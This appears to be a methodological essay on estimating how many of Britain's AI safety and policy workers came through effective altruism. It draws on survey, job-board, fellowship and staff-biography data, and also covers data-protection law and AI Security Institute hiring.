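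Students are another reason to think the estimate is too high. The 2019 question seems to have covered study and research as well as paid jobs, and 23.4% of British respondents in 2024 were students. If respondents who work on AI are as likely to be students as other respondents, removing students lowers the estimate from 33% to 25%. This correction is slightly too large, because some students also have jobs in the field.

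People who have dropped the label are the hardest to account for. Someone who joined a student EA group in 2016, took a job in AI safety and lost interest in the movement after the FTX bankruptcy will probably ignore the survey. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* notes the same problem with its questions on what keeps people involved, because people who were driven away no longer take the survey. If 30 people in the British workforce had come in through EA and since left the movement, the share under the first-contact definition would be at least (91 + 30) ÷ 275 = 44%. The 30 is invented, and the survey can't be used to estimate the real number.

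### Which definition the estimate fits

The 33% comes closest to the identity definition but is looser, since only 61.6% of respondents in 2020 agreed that they felt part of the EA community. If the same were true of those who work on AI, people who feel part of the community would make up about 20% of the workforce. The true figure is probably nearer 33%, because Rethink Priorities found that feeling part of the community is closely associated with engagement, and most effective altruists with jobs in AI safety are highly engaged. Feeling part of the community is also not quite the same as calling oneself an effective altruist.

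In 2024, 59.2% of survey respondents said that 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved in EA, and 34.1% named at least one of its services (the website, podcast, job board or careers conversations) among the biggest positive influences on their ability to do good in the previous twelve months. These figures don't show what share of AI safety workers got their jobs through 80,000 Hours, because both cover effective altruists working on every kind of problem, and the higher one is about joining the movement.

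The 59.2% figure also depends on how people reached the survey. When Rethink Priorities removed respondents who had come through 80,000 Hours, it fell to 53.2%, and the share who had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. The same problem affects any question about an organisation that also distributes the survey.

The 34.1% gives a tentative lower bound for part of the help definition. If it holds for the 91 effective altruists in the British workforce, about 31 of them, or 11% of the 275, had significant help from 80,000 Hours within a single year. Including help in earlier years would raise that figure, as would including grants and fellowships from other EA bodies, and people like Ruth, who had help but do not call themselves effective altruists.

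## Estimating from careers-service and fellowship records

The EA Survey collects data on what people in the movement do. Careers services and fellowships keep lists of people they have helped, whether or not those people call themselves effective altruists, which suits the help definition. But the lists cover the whole world, and those from careers services cover many causes besides AI, so most of the work is narrowing them to AI safety and policy workers in Britain.

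### What 80,000 Hours counts

The 80,000 Hours job board links to adverts on other organisations' websites. In 2024 it carried 5,498 vacancies, and users clicked through to them 961,519 times. Few of those clicks lead to a job, and 80,000 Hours relies on users and employers to report the ones that do. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it knew of 142 people who had landed an opportunity in 2024 that they found on the board, which could be a job, a volunteer project or a grant. 80,000 Hours warns that this count could be too low by up to a factor of three, because reports come in late or not at all, so the true number could be as high as about 430.

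Animal Advocacy Careers, a careers service for animal welfare, has the same problem. Its *Program 1 achievements* (2022) reports about 14,000 clicks on its job board in nine months, but only eight known placements in a year and a half.

80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 employers and found around 181 new placements, according to its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025. "New" seems to mean new to 80,000 Hours, so some of the 181 may date from earlier years, and placements did not necessarily rise from 142 to 181.

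80,000 Hours also searches its database for people who might fit an employer's vacancy and sends the employer a list of candidates. This service is smaller, but its results are easier to trace. Between 2023 and the review, it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. The service has grown quickly since. In *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, a forum post from summer 2026, De Santis reports more than 40 people placed since 2025, and 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter.

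De Santis also reports that roughly half the people eventually hired for these roles were never in 80,000 Hours' database of over 16,000 candidates, even though the employers focus on AI and are close enough to 80,000 Hours to ask for its help. Being in the database may mean only that someone once filled in a form.

The number of advice calls is the least useful of the records. Advisers held 5,078 calls from 2021 to 2024. If 13.5% were with people in Britain, the same share as in the EA Survey, there were about 690 such calls, more than twice the 330 people in the middle denominator (all staff in Britain working on severe AI risks). Either nearly everyone in the field or hardly anyone could have had a call, and the only way to find out is to match callers' names with staff names.

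### Finding the British jobs

80,000 Hours publishes a breakdown of job-board placements by organisation, going back to 2018. An estimate of the British share should start there and keep only employers with staff in Britain. It should split placements at international companies such as Google DeepMind by office. It should also exclude the movement's own organisations, since running an EA charity's payroll is not AI safety work. One row, for example, includes posts at Effective Ventures Operations, part of the charity that used to house 80,000 Hours.

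The next step is to divide the remaining placements by the number of people those employers hired over the same years, rather than by their current staff. GovAI grew from about 30 full-time staff to 40 during 2025, so it hired at least ten people. Two placements there that year would be at most a fifth of its hires but a twentieth of its staff.

Where the breakdown does not give a clear British figure, the share of AI roles on the board is a rough guide. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 105 AI-related roles a month in 2024, or 1,260 over the year, which is 23% of the vacancies published. The share of placements in AI is probably higher, because the board's users care about AI more than most people do.

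Non-profits posted the most AI roles, but 80,000 Hours concedes that this may be because it is a non-profit itself and knows other non-profits. Employers also tell it they want senior people, but such posts are often never advertised. The board therefore covers small charities well, and companies and senior staff badly. An estimate of the effective-altruist share based on employers that use the board will be too high for the field as a whole.

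### What the 20.8% measures

In the survey of 91 organisations, 45 gave usable answers about where their best applicants came from, and people from the job board made up around 20.8% of top candidates at those 45. This does not show that a fifth of the AI safety workforce comes from effective altruism.

The 20.8% figure covers employers worldwide, including those that don't work on AI. It also measures top candidates rather than hires. A fifth of top candidates become a fifth of hires only if employers choose among them without regard to where they came from, and an employer with a strong internal applicant or a former fellow available may not. The share for the other 46 organisations is also unknown. If the 20.8% is a simple average and those 46 got none of their top candidates from the board, the average over all 91 falls to about 10%.

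The larger problem is that many of the board's users may not be effective altruists. 80,000 Hours has spent heavily since 2022 to reach people who had never heard of it, and *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* describes growing the EA community as one of the reasons. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* records a $3 million grant for this outreach. By mid-2025 80,000 Hours had spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships, and its newsletter had grown from about 171,000 subscribers at the end of 2021 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2022 advert for someone to run the job board, the board was the second most common way into the website, after the homepage. So a machine-learning engineer can see a sponsored video, open the job board, apply for a post in London and get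 it without learning what effective altruism is.

In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents had heard of EA before they came across the service. Respondents described their engagement with EA as "high" (15%), "considerable" (23%), "moderate" (34%), "mild" (24%) or none (4%). "Mild" meant something like having read a few articles. If the 20.8% held for hires in Britain, and board users there had the same mix, people with at least moderate engagement would make up 15% of hires, and those with high or considerable engagement 8%.

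Even these figures are probably too high. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey on the EA Forum and emailed people it had already advised or knew it had helped, although it also bought adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The survey also took place before most of the marketing money was spent. Employers reported in 2025 that the job board was sending more weak applicants than the year before, as one would expect if newer users are less committed.

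### What became of the fellows

Fellowship records list people who had months of training, which is much stronger help than a job advert. As with the EA Survey, though, the share of fellows who work in the field is not the same as the share of the field's workers who were fellows.

Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes that Clay thought could lead straight into a job. MATS, the research-training programme, supplied 218 and GovAI 118. Of the 647, 12.4% had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards. Clay takes the first figure as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual chain of programmes. That seems right, but these recruits may still come from within EA, since someone can spend three years in a university EA group, attend EA conferences and talk to an 80,000 Hours adviser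 without doing a fellowship.

Clay's lists are incomplete. They show nine people who moved between GovAI and another policy fellowship, IAPS, yet only four of the twelve IAPS fellows listed had done any other fellowship. MATS had about 157 alumni by summer 2023 and went on to run at least three more programmes, so a count of 218 looks too low. Clay also had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged by eye who did.

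In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of the 157 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The combined 78% could be far from the true share for all alumni, because those who have left the field have little reason to reply. About 56 respondents were in the field and about 85 alumni did not reply, so the total in the field could be anywhere from 56 (36%), if no non-respondents were in it, to 141 (90%), if all of them were. The true share is probably in the upper half of that range, since Clay used public profiles, which do not depend on replies, and found a proportion still in the field similar to the survey's.

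GovAI says that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, which for GovAI include technical AI safety. The workforce as defined here includes both AI governance and technical AI safety, so the share of alumni in it must be somewhat above 60%. GovAI lists the AISI, Google DeepMind and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, among the places its fellows and visiting scholars have gone, but such lists don't show how many people went to each. GovAI has recently built a database of alumni careers that probably contains the figures needed, and a researcher could ask how many of the people in it work in Britain.

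Clay's total of 647 former fellows allows a rough check on the whole field. If 49% to 78% of them work in AI safety, as in the MATS survey, that is 317 to 505 people. McAleese counted 1,100 people worldwide, and the total would be 1,650 if that count missed a third of the field. Former fellows would then make up 19% to 46% of the workforce. Including independent researchers, whom McAleese mostly left out, makes the top of this range too high, while gaps in Clay's lists make it too low. None of these figures is specific to Britain.

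### British recruits in 2024

A year's placements should be compared with the number of people who joined the workforce that year. The middle estimate of the workforce was about 275 in December 2024. It would have been about 216 a year earlier at the growth rate used to get that figure, so the workforce grew by about 59. If a tenth of the 216 left during the year, which is a guess, employers also replaced about 22 people, for a total of about 80 recruits.

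The table estimates how many of the 80 each set of records would claim.

| Record | Calculation for 2024 | Recruits in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours job board | 142 placements × 75% paid jobs × one third in AI × one quarter in Britain × 2 for unreported cases | 18 |
| 80,000 Hours candidate lists | 4.5 placements × one quarter in Britain | 1 |
| GovAI fellowship | 36 fellows × 60% in the field × half in Britain | 11 |
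| MATS | 78 fellows × 49% in the field × one fifth in Britain | 8 |
| Sum | | 38 |

The 142, the 60% and the 49% are published figures. The 4.5 comes from assuming that 15 of the 24 candidate-list placements were in 2025, as the review suggests, and that the other nine were split evenly over the previous two years. The 36 is calculated from GovAI's statement that its 81 fellows in 2025 were a 125% increase, although the same report elsewhere gives the 2025 number as 74. The 78 is MATS's 157 early alumni spread over two years. The quarter for Britain is its share of McAleese's headcount. Everything else is a guess, including the doubling for unreported placements, which is the middle of the range that 80,000 Hours allows. The job-board estimate would be 9 recruits without that doubling and 27 with the full factor of three.

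Dividing 38 by 80 gives 48%, which is too high for these four records, because some people are on more than one list.

### One person on several lists

Ruth, the invented researcher, found her fellowship through an advert on the 80,000 Hours job board. If she told 80,000 Hours, she is counted both as one of its placements and as one of the fellowship's alumni. If the AISI then picked her name from a candidate list, she would be on a third record. Such overlap is common. 80,000 Hours counts fellowships among its "other placements" and names MATS as one it is especially pleased to see people enter. De Santis describes a job advert for someone to build up the candidate database, and the role includes forming partnerships with fellowships. Clay's nine programmes have 665 entries but only 647 different people, so 18 entries are presumably repeats.

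Job boards also overlap. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers service, Probably Good. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* reports that the board has begun to carry full-time jobs, so two boards can now legitimately count the same hire.

In the example, the 38 entries could represent as few as 18 people, if everyone on the shorter lists had also used the job board. The share is therefore between 23% and 48%, before accounting for any other error. For a middle figure, suppose one person did both fellowships, leaving 18 former fellows, and six of those also found their job through the board. The total is then 18 + 18 − 6 + 1 = 31 people, or 39%.

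The organisations could count the overlap instead of guessing it. If each scrambled its alumni's email addresses with the same one-way formula, they could compare the results to see how many people appear on two lists without revealing anyone's identity.

The example leaves out advice calls, grants, student groups and the seven other fellowships in Clay's data, and including them would raise the share. But 12 of the 31 people had no recorded help except a job advert. If an advert is too slight to count as an EA route, the total falls to 19 people, or 24%.

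### People who would have got there anyway

Someone who found a job through the board might otherwise have seen the same advert on LinkedIn. Placement records rarely show whether a person would have found the job anyway, so they are weak evidence under the counterfactual definition.

The records that come closest are from 80,000 Hours, which identified 15 searches in 2025 where the employer hired someone it had not been considering and who had not applied by another route. It concludes that these roles would probably have gone unfilled otherwise. But a person hired this way may have left another AI safety job, in which case the field gained nobody.

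An alternative is to ask people whether a service changed their careers. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours reports that 266 of the 2,138 people who took its 2022 user survey, about 12%, thought there was a more than 30% chance that the service had caused them to take a new job or graduate course. Koehler says that it is hard to estimate response rates and what people would have done otherwise, and that 80,000 Hours gives little weight to its own estimates of how much it has changed people's careers. Animal Advocacy Careers interviews each person it places and adjusts its count of placements for what would have happened otherwise. This is slower but better, because an interviewer can ask what other offers the person had.

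Fellowships can estimate their effect better by also tracking the applicants they reject. GovAI had 18,000 applications for 81 places in 2025, so it must have rejected many strong candidates, some of whom will have found work in the field anyway. Suppose that 60% of fellows were in the field a year later, and 35% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship would then be the reason 25 of every 100 fellows were in the field, or about 40% of those who stayed. The 35% is invented, and even with real data this comparison would understate the effect of EA as a whole, because some of those who narrowly missed out will have gone on to another fellowship with the same funders.

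Applying that reasoning to the 31 people in the example gives a much smaller share. Suppose the chance of being outside the field without EA is 15% for each of the 12 who only used the job board, 40% for each of the 12 who only did a fellowship, 50% for each of the six who did both, and 40% for the one from a candidate list. The total is then 1.8 + 4.8 + 3 + 0.4 = 10 people, or 13% of the year's recruits. Halving all the chances gives 6%, and doubling them gives 25%. The same records have now produced estimates of 48%, 39%, 24% and 13%, of which only the 48% is a mistake.

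Adding up each programme's own claims would bring back the double counting. Without the fellowship, Ruth would have had a one-in-three chance of being outside the field, and without the job board she would not have heard of the fellowship. Each programme can fairly claim a third of her career, but together they changed only a third of it. When either programme would have been enough alone, the total is too low, because each claims nothing even though the person would have done something else with neither.

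Founders are harder to include in the estimate. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, the London group with 19 staff in McAleese's count, would not exist without the programme. This adds at most one person to the numerator on the narrow reading of the counterfactual, which leaves existing employers in place, but could add most of Apollo's staff on the wider reading.

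## Estimating from staff biographies

Careers services know whom they helped, but often not where those people work now. By contrast, everyone on an organisation's team page is part of the workforce by definition, so the page provides the denominator. The remaining work is to find out how each person got there.

### The coding procedure

Everyone working on the estimate should use copies of the team pages saved on the same day, because staff change quickly. GovAI's *Team* page listed 38 staff in the second half of 2025 and 60 in 2026, and only 20 people were on both lists. The date each copy was saved should be recorded too, because the copyright line can be out of date. On the version with 38 names it reads 2024, although several of those people joined in 2025.

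The next step is to remove everyone who isn't staff from each page. GovAI has 60 employees and 26 affiliates. Four of the affiliates work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, so counting affiliates as staff would count these people twice. Names also need checking by eye. Between the two versions of GovAI's page, one surname changed and another was shortened to an initial, so a program that matched exact names would find 18 people in common instead of 20.

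The coders then need a codebook, written before anyone reads a biography, that defines what counts as a sign of an EA route. The first marker is past work at an EA organisation. 80,000 Hours clearly qualifies. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is harder to classify, because it opened in 2005, before the movement existed, but later shared people and funders with it. The simplest solution is to calculate the total both with and without the institute. A person's present employer should not count towards this marker, because that would repeat the employer definition.

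The second marker is an EA-funded fellowship or grant, which fits the help definition. The coder should note the year and leave out grants to people already in the field. A public pledge, such as Giving What We Can's, comes closer to the identity definition, but someone who gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities may have taken a job in AI for unrelated reasons.

The last marker is public statements, which can be evidence for or against a link to effective altruism. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge has published interviews with its researchers that include a question about their motives. One said they had started working on existential risk "somewhat by accident". That is better evidence of how they first came to the field than any job title, though a chance route can still involve an effective altruist.

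Each marker needs its own column, because the markers fit different definitions of an effective altruist. Ruth, the invented researcher, would have a mark only in the fellowship column, not in the pledge column. If her biography mentioned only her present post, her code would be "unknown".

Two people should code every name independently. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

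κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The table shows how coders A and B might classify 60 invented staff.

| | B: marker | B: full biography, no marker | B: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: marker | 15 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| A: full biography, no marker | 1 | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| A: unknown | 2 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 31 | 60 |

They agree on 15 + 9 + 26 = 50 people, or 83%. If each had assigned the same number of each code at random, they would have agreed on (17 × 18 + 13 × 11 + 30 × 31) ÷ 60² = 38%. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 0.73. Many researchers call anything above 0.6 "substantial" agreement, following a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and called arbitrary. A third person then settles the ten disagreements.

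When few people have a marker, kappa can be low even if the coders agree on nearly everyone. If A marks two of 60 people and B marks only one, a different person, they agree on 95% of the staff but kappa is slightly below zero. It is therefore better to publish the raw agreement too. Neither figure measures accuracy, because two coders who read the same short biography will both miss a fellowship it leaves out.

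### What the team pages contain

Apollo Research's *About* page had 37 staff entries in a 2026 version, nearly twice McAleese's count of 19 from the year before. Every entry has a job title, which is "Member of Technical Staff" for 27 of them, but one has no name. Apollo opened an office in San Francisco in 2026, and the page does not show which staff work there.

An older version of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Team* page listed 11 staff, again with names and titles only. Three had AI policy in their titles and two had biosecurity. Open Philanthropy gave the centre £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million more that it raised elsewhere. If coders treated this funding as an EA marker for all staff, they would count the biosecurity specialists and the operations manager. It is also unclear whether the centre would pass the test of getting more than half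 its income from EA donors. If it raised £3 million from others, Open Philanthropy's share would be £7 million of £10 million, but if it raised £7 million from others, that share would be exactly half.

In Cambridge, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page covers the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a third centre on human-inspired AI. It lists 53 people, 27 of whom the institute classes as academic staff. Most job titles include the person's centre, which helps because the centres differ in funding and subject. The Leverhulme Centre started with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, according to CSaP, a Cambridge centre that connects researchers with policymakers. The trust is a general research funder with no particular tie to EA.

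An older list from CSER names 18 full-time staff, with 26 affiliates and 29 alumni listed separately. The researchers' job titles give their rank but seldom their subject, and CSER studies biological and environmental risks as well as AI. McAleese counted three of its people as working on AI. A coder who included all 18 would measure EA's share of existential-risk scholars, a different group that may be more sympathetic to EA.

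The GovAI, Apollo, Long-Term Resilience and Cambridge lists contain a total of 161 names but no staff biographies, so coders using only these lists would have to classify all 161 people as unknown.

Individual staff pages help a little. One page at GovAI has three sentences, covering the person's duties, two earlier employers and a degree. GovAI's annual report has longer biographies, but only for its five senior leaders. For everyone else, the coders have to search LinkedIn, personal websites, funders' grant databases and fellowships' lists of alumni. These sources overrepresent people who had help getting into AI safety, because funders publish the names of people they paid and nobody publishes a list of those who got in without help.

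### Bounds for the unknowns

Suppose that after the third person has settled the disagreements, 18 of the 60 invented staff have a marker, 12 have full biographies without one and 30 remain unknown. Worst-case bounds count the unknown people first as all no and then as all yes:

lowest share = 18 ÷ 60 = 30%

highest share = (18 + 30) ÷ 60 = 80%

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of staff whose status is unknown, here 50 percentage points. Finding full biographies for 15 more people will halve the gap, whatever those biographies show.

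Dropping the unknowns and reporting 18 ÷ 30 = 60% usually overestimates the share. A coder can put someone in the first group from a single line about a fellowship, but needs to see a complete career to put them in the second. Short biographies can therefore only place people in the first group or leave them unknown.

For example, suppose the true share is 40%, and 20 of the 60 staff have full biographies. Of those 20, eight took an EA route and 12 did not, and the coders classify all 20 correctly. Of the 40 with short biographies, 16 took an EA route, but only ten of those 16 biographies mention it. The coders therefore have 18 marked, 12 cleared and 30 unknown, which matches the figures above. Dropping the unknowns gives an estimate of 60% instead of 40%.

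The solution is to record whether each biography is complete before looking for markers, then calculate the share among only the complete ones. In the example, that gives 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. In practice, senior people are more likely to have complete biographies, and they may have entered the field by a different route from recent recruits, so this figure should appear alongside the bounds.

### Correcting for coding errors

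The bounds assume that the coders are right about everyone they classify. Coders who study a larger group will make mistakes in both directions, but they can correct the total if they know roughly how often they make each kind. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose coders mark 35% of all staff and treat everyone else, including the unknowns, as unmarked. They detect 60% of the people who really took an EA route, and they correctly clear 95% of those who did not. The 35% is then a mixture of true cases they found and others they marked by mistake:

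0.35 = 0.60 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (observed share + clearance rate − 1) ÷ (detection rate + clearance rate − 1)

= (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 55%

In a group of 200 staff, about 109 took an EA route. The coders find 65 of them and wrongly mark five of the other 91, so they mark 70 people, or 35% of the staff.

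The corrected share depends most on the detection rate. It falls to 40% if coders detect 80% of true cases and rises to 67% if they detect half. Changing the clearance rate from 95% to 90% only lowers it from 55% to 50%. At a detection rate of 35% the formula gives 100%, and below that it gives more than 100%, which means that one of the inputs is wrong.

The coders need evidence for the 60% detection rate. They could privately ask a sample of the staff whether they took an EA route and compare the answers with the codes. If 40 people answered, 20 said they had, and the coders had marked 12 of those 20, the estimated rate would be 60%. But with only 20 people, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The corrected share would be 88% at the low end of that interval and 41% at the high end, so a single corrected figure based on 40 answers can easily look more precise than it is.

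A single detection rate will not work for the whole field. Staff at small charities often have personal websites and thank their funders, whereas officials, including those at the AISI, disclose much less. Applying a rate measured among charity staff to a government office would make the office's corrected share too low.

### Press reports of EA links

Journalists have traced EA links in British AI policy since 2023, but they start from the links and work back to the people. Politico's September 2023 story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Rishi Sunak's AI plans followed connections between advisers, research groups and funders, and did not count staff. The Citizens and Byline Times both referred to the story a month later in their own reports on the Frontier AI Taskforce.

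The Citizens linked two of its four subjects to EA partly through blog posts and a home that one of them had shared with the head of a grant-making body. Byline Times added a seat on the board of an organisation that had received $5 million from the FTX founder's fund. Counting links that run from a person through an organisation to a donor would link EA to everyone at every organisation with a Coefficient Giving grant, whatever their job.

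The Citizens also applied its markers unevenly. It tied one adviser to Google because the company had given his research institute $10 million, but it mentioned the institute's $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy only in someone else's profile. If a grant to a person's institute counts as a link, three of the four had an EA link, and if it doesn't, the adviser's link to Google should be dropped too.

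The two versions also differ in their details. The Citizens listed five grants to one academic, totalling $2.34 million. Byline Times reported that the academic had "personally received" this money, although research grants normally go to a university and pay for students and equipment. The five grants also add only one person to the numerator.

The reports left out people who would lower the estimated share and people who would raise it. The Frontier AI Taskforce's published biographies include a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and neither report mentions her. Computer Weekly reported that the taskforce's director had previously run Sunak's domestic private office. But the campaigners also missed some of the best evidence for their own case. Computer Weekly quoted the taskforce as having hired researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and three American safety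 groups that Open Philanthropy had funded: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The taskforce said these researchers had over 50 years of experience between them but did not say how many came from each place, so the effective-altruist share can't be calculated from this either.

Neither The Citizens nor Byline Times printed a reply from anyone they had profiled. Byline Times asked the science department whether one adviser still had a financial interest in OpenAI and what the department's conflict-of-interest policy meant in practice, but got no answer. In America the replies have mostly come from the movement's defenders. One effective altruist complained that Politico, in its American coverage, demanded much less evidence for criticism of EA than for its defence. Roytburg (2025), in Fortune, quotes a man who laughed off the charge that EA had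 become quasi-religious by saying that a cult that saved 50,000 lives a year "would be some cult". Replies like these don't help measure coding errors, because a coder needs the people named to confirm or deny the particular link.

### Data protection

A spreadsheet that labels named people as effective altruists is personal data, probably of the kind that British law protects most. Article 9 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) restricts the use of data "revealing" a person's philosophical beliefs, as well as data on health, religion and political opinions.

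No British court seems to have decided whether effective altruism is a philosophical belief. The best guide is the equality law test that an appeal judge set out in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a case about an employee's beliefs on climate change. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on currently available information. It must also concern a weighty aspect of human life, be serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. One employment tribunal rejected vegetarianism in 2019, partly because vegetarians have so many different reasons for not eating meat, and another accepted ethical veganism in 2020.

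Someone who gives away a tenth of their income and chose their career to do the most good looks much like the vegan. Someone who once went to an EA conference because a friend was going looks more like the vegetarian, or like neither. EA members' commitment to doing as much good as they can seems to be a belief in the required sense, because it is meant to stay fixed. An opponent could argue that EA fails the second part of the test because its members say they will change their minds when the evidence changes, but that applies to their view of which problem is most pressing.

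A fellowship on a CV doesn't by itself reveal a belief. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says that whether an inference falls under Article 9 depends on how certain it is and whether the researcher draws it deliberately. A study that sorts people by their links to EA is at least close to drawing that inference deliberately. The cautious course is to treat the whole dataset as belief data and record only facts, such as the name and year of a fellowship, with no column for whether the person is an effective altruist.

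The researcher then needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, usually legitimate interests or, for a university, its public task. The researcher must also meet a condition under Article 9. One condition covers research and statistics in the public interest, provided that the researcher keeps no more data than the study needs, makes no decisions about the individuals and is unlikely to cause them substantial damage or distress. Another covers beliefs that people have manifestly made public themselves, which would include an announced pledge but not a belief inferred from past jobs and grants. Journalists have a separate exemption for publication in the public interest, so a researcher isn't entitled to name someone just because a newspaper has.

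Article 14 requires the researcher to tell people within a month, because the data weren't collected from them directly. There is an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, but it's hard to claim for a few hundred staff when organisations such as GovAI publish work email addresses on individual pages. Staff who are contacted can correct mistakes, and their corrections show how often the coders went wrong. They can also object to being included. The letters should go out after the coders have saved the pages, in case some people edit their biographies. The researcher should write a data protection impact assessment before any of this starts, and keep the names in a separate file from the codes.

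Published totals can still reveal how individuals were classified. If all 11 staff of a small think tank had a marker, "11 of 11" would reveal that each of them had one. Researchers should therefore combine employers with few staff into one group and withhold any count that is very small or very close to the group's size. Updates can also reveal a classification. If a published total went from 18 of 60 to 17 of 59 after one resignation, everyone in the office would know how the coders had classified the person who left.

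## Estimating the share at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute had more staff than any other British organisation in McAleese's count, but outsiders can find out very little about how they got their jobs. GovAI and Apollo Research list their staff, while the Institute's "About" page names six leaders and describes everyone else in two sentences.

At the growth rates McAleese found, the middle workforce (everyone in Britain who works on severe AI risks) would number about 410 to 460 by December 2026. If the institute has 150 staff, it employs about a third of them. An error of 30 percentage points in the estimate of the institute's effective-altruist share would then change the national estimate by about ten points.

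### Headcount

McAleese estimated that the institute had 75 staff in September 2025, 50 of them technical. The 2025 to 2026 annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), records growth to over 100 technical staff. The institute's website gave the same number in November 2026, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported "roughly 100 employees" in May, a figure that probably covers only technical staff.

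An older official figure includes staff outside the institute. In February 2024 a minister told Parliament that the institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate together had roughly 200 officials, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Parallel Parliament's copy of the written answer. The minister added that at least 15 other departments had teams working on AI risks, and that DSIT did not know their size.

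Nobody seems to publish the number of non-technical staff. McAleese's figures had one for every two technical staff, and at that ratio 100 technical staff would mean a total of about 150 people. That total may soon be out of date. The institute has £66 million a year, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced a further £120 million for it in October 2026.

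### Hiring by competition and by exception

The law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, and a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces this. Many of the institute's technical staff, however, joined under exceptions to the rule. Hiring everyone through open competition would make it hard for any one network to dominate.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from recruitment on merit when the needs of the civil service justify it. Owen, in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, wrote as the Commission's interim head that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in fields such as AI. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute asked for help in 2024. Its candidates expected to start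 work about a week after applying. The Commission tried out "class approvals", which approve a set number of exceptional appointments before the department has chosen the people. In return, the institute had to keep to agreed types of role and give candidates technical and behavioural interviews.

The best-paid of these appointments are public. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 institute appointees, with notification dates from April to October 2025. All 15 had approval for 24 months, at a grade or salary equivalent to a government director's. Their jobs ranged from head of alignment to software engineer. Exceptions are common at lower grades too. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request covers exceptional appointments across the department from 4 July to 19 August 2024, and five of the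 15 rows in its table are for technical staff at the institute.

An exception removes the duty to hold an open competition, so recruiters can directly approach people they have heard of. The AI Security Institute's job description *Deputy Director Talent Operations* refers to a specialist team that "proactively sources and recruits" staff. Many people in the field know each other through EA, so direct recruitment probably raises the EA share somewhat, though it could lower it if the recruiters mainly contact engineers at Google.

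Exceptions also make any staff list go out of date quickly. The 15 appointments end in 2027 unless the Commission agrees to extend them or the institute makes them permanent through a Commission-approved process.

Policy and operations jobs look much more like ordinary civil service jobs. The AI Security Institute advertised its *Strategy Lead* job at £54,415 and asked for a deep understanding of how Whitehall works. According to its careers page, applicants for non-technical roles must meet the civil service's nationality rules, while technical roles are open to almost all nationalities. Technical and non-technical roles draw on different pools of people, so they need separate estimates.

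The AI Security Institute pays technical staff outside the usual scales, combining a base salary with a "technical talent allowance". Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000. In June 2026 the institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, compared with £100,000 to £162,500 in its *Director AISI* advert. The institute still pays much less than AI companies do, and the New York Times reports that many staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars.

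A sacrifice on that scale is not necessarily a sign of effective altruism. The institute's chair, a technology investor who sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, explained the decision by saying that government has a role in getting the technology right. Many people accepted low pay for public service long before effective altruism existed.

### What an advert on an EA board shows

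EA channels advertise the institute's vacancies. The 80,000 Hours job board page *UK Government, AI Security Institute* showed six open roles in June 2026. The movement's own opportunities board listed a full-time post in London, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. Someone on the EA Forum pointed out more than 20 openings at once. Some GovAI alumni have also joined the institute.

None of this shows that an effective altruist got a job. Job boards choose what to list, so a vacancy can appear on one without the institute doing anything. An AI system wrote the text of the opportunities-board listing, according to a notice at the bottom. The same vacancies are also open to everyone else. In January 2024, adverts on Wired-Gov, a site for government notices, directed people interested in research engineer posts to the public Civil Service Jobs site. In October 2026, the institute's own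 public job board listed a post in the same agentic-risk team that had advertised on the EA board.

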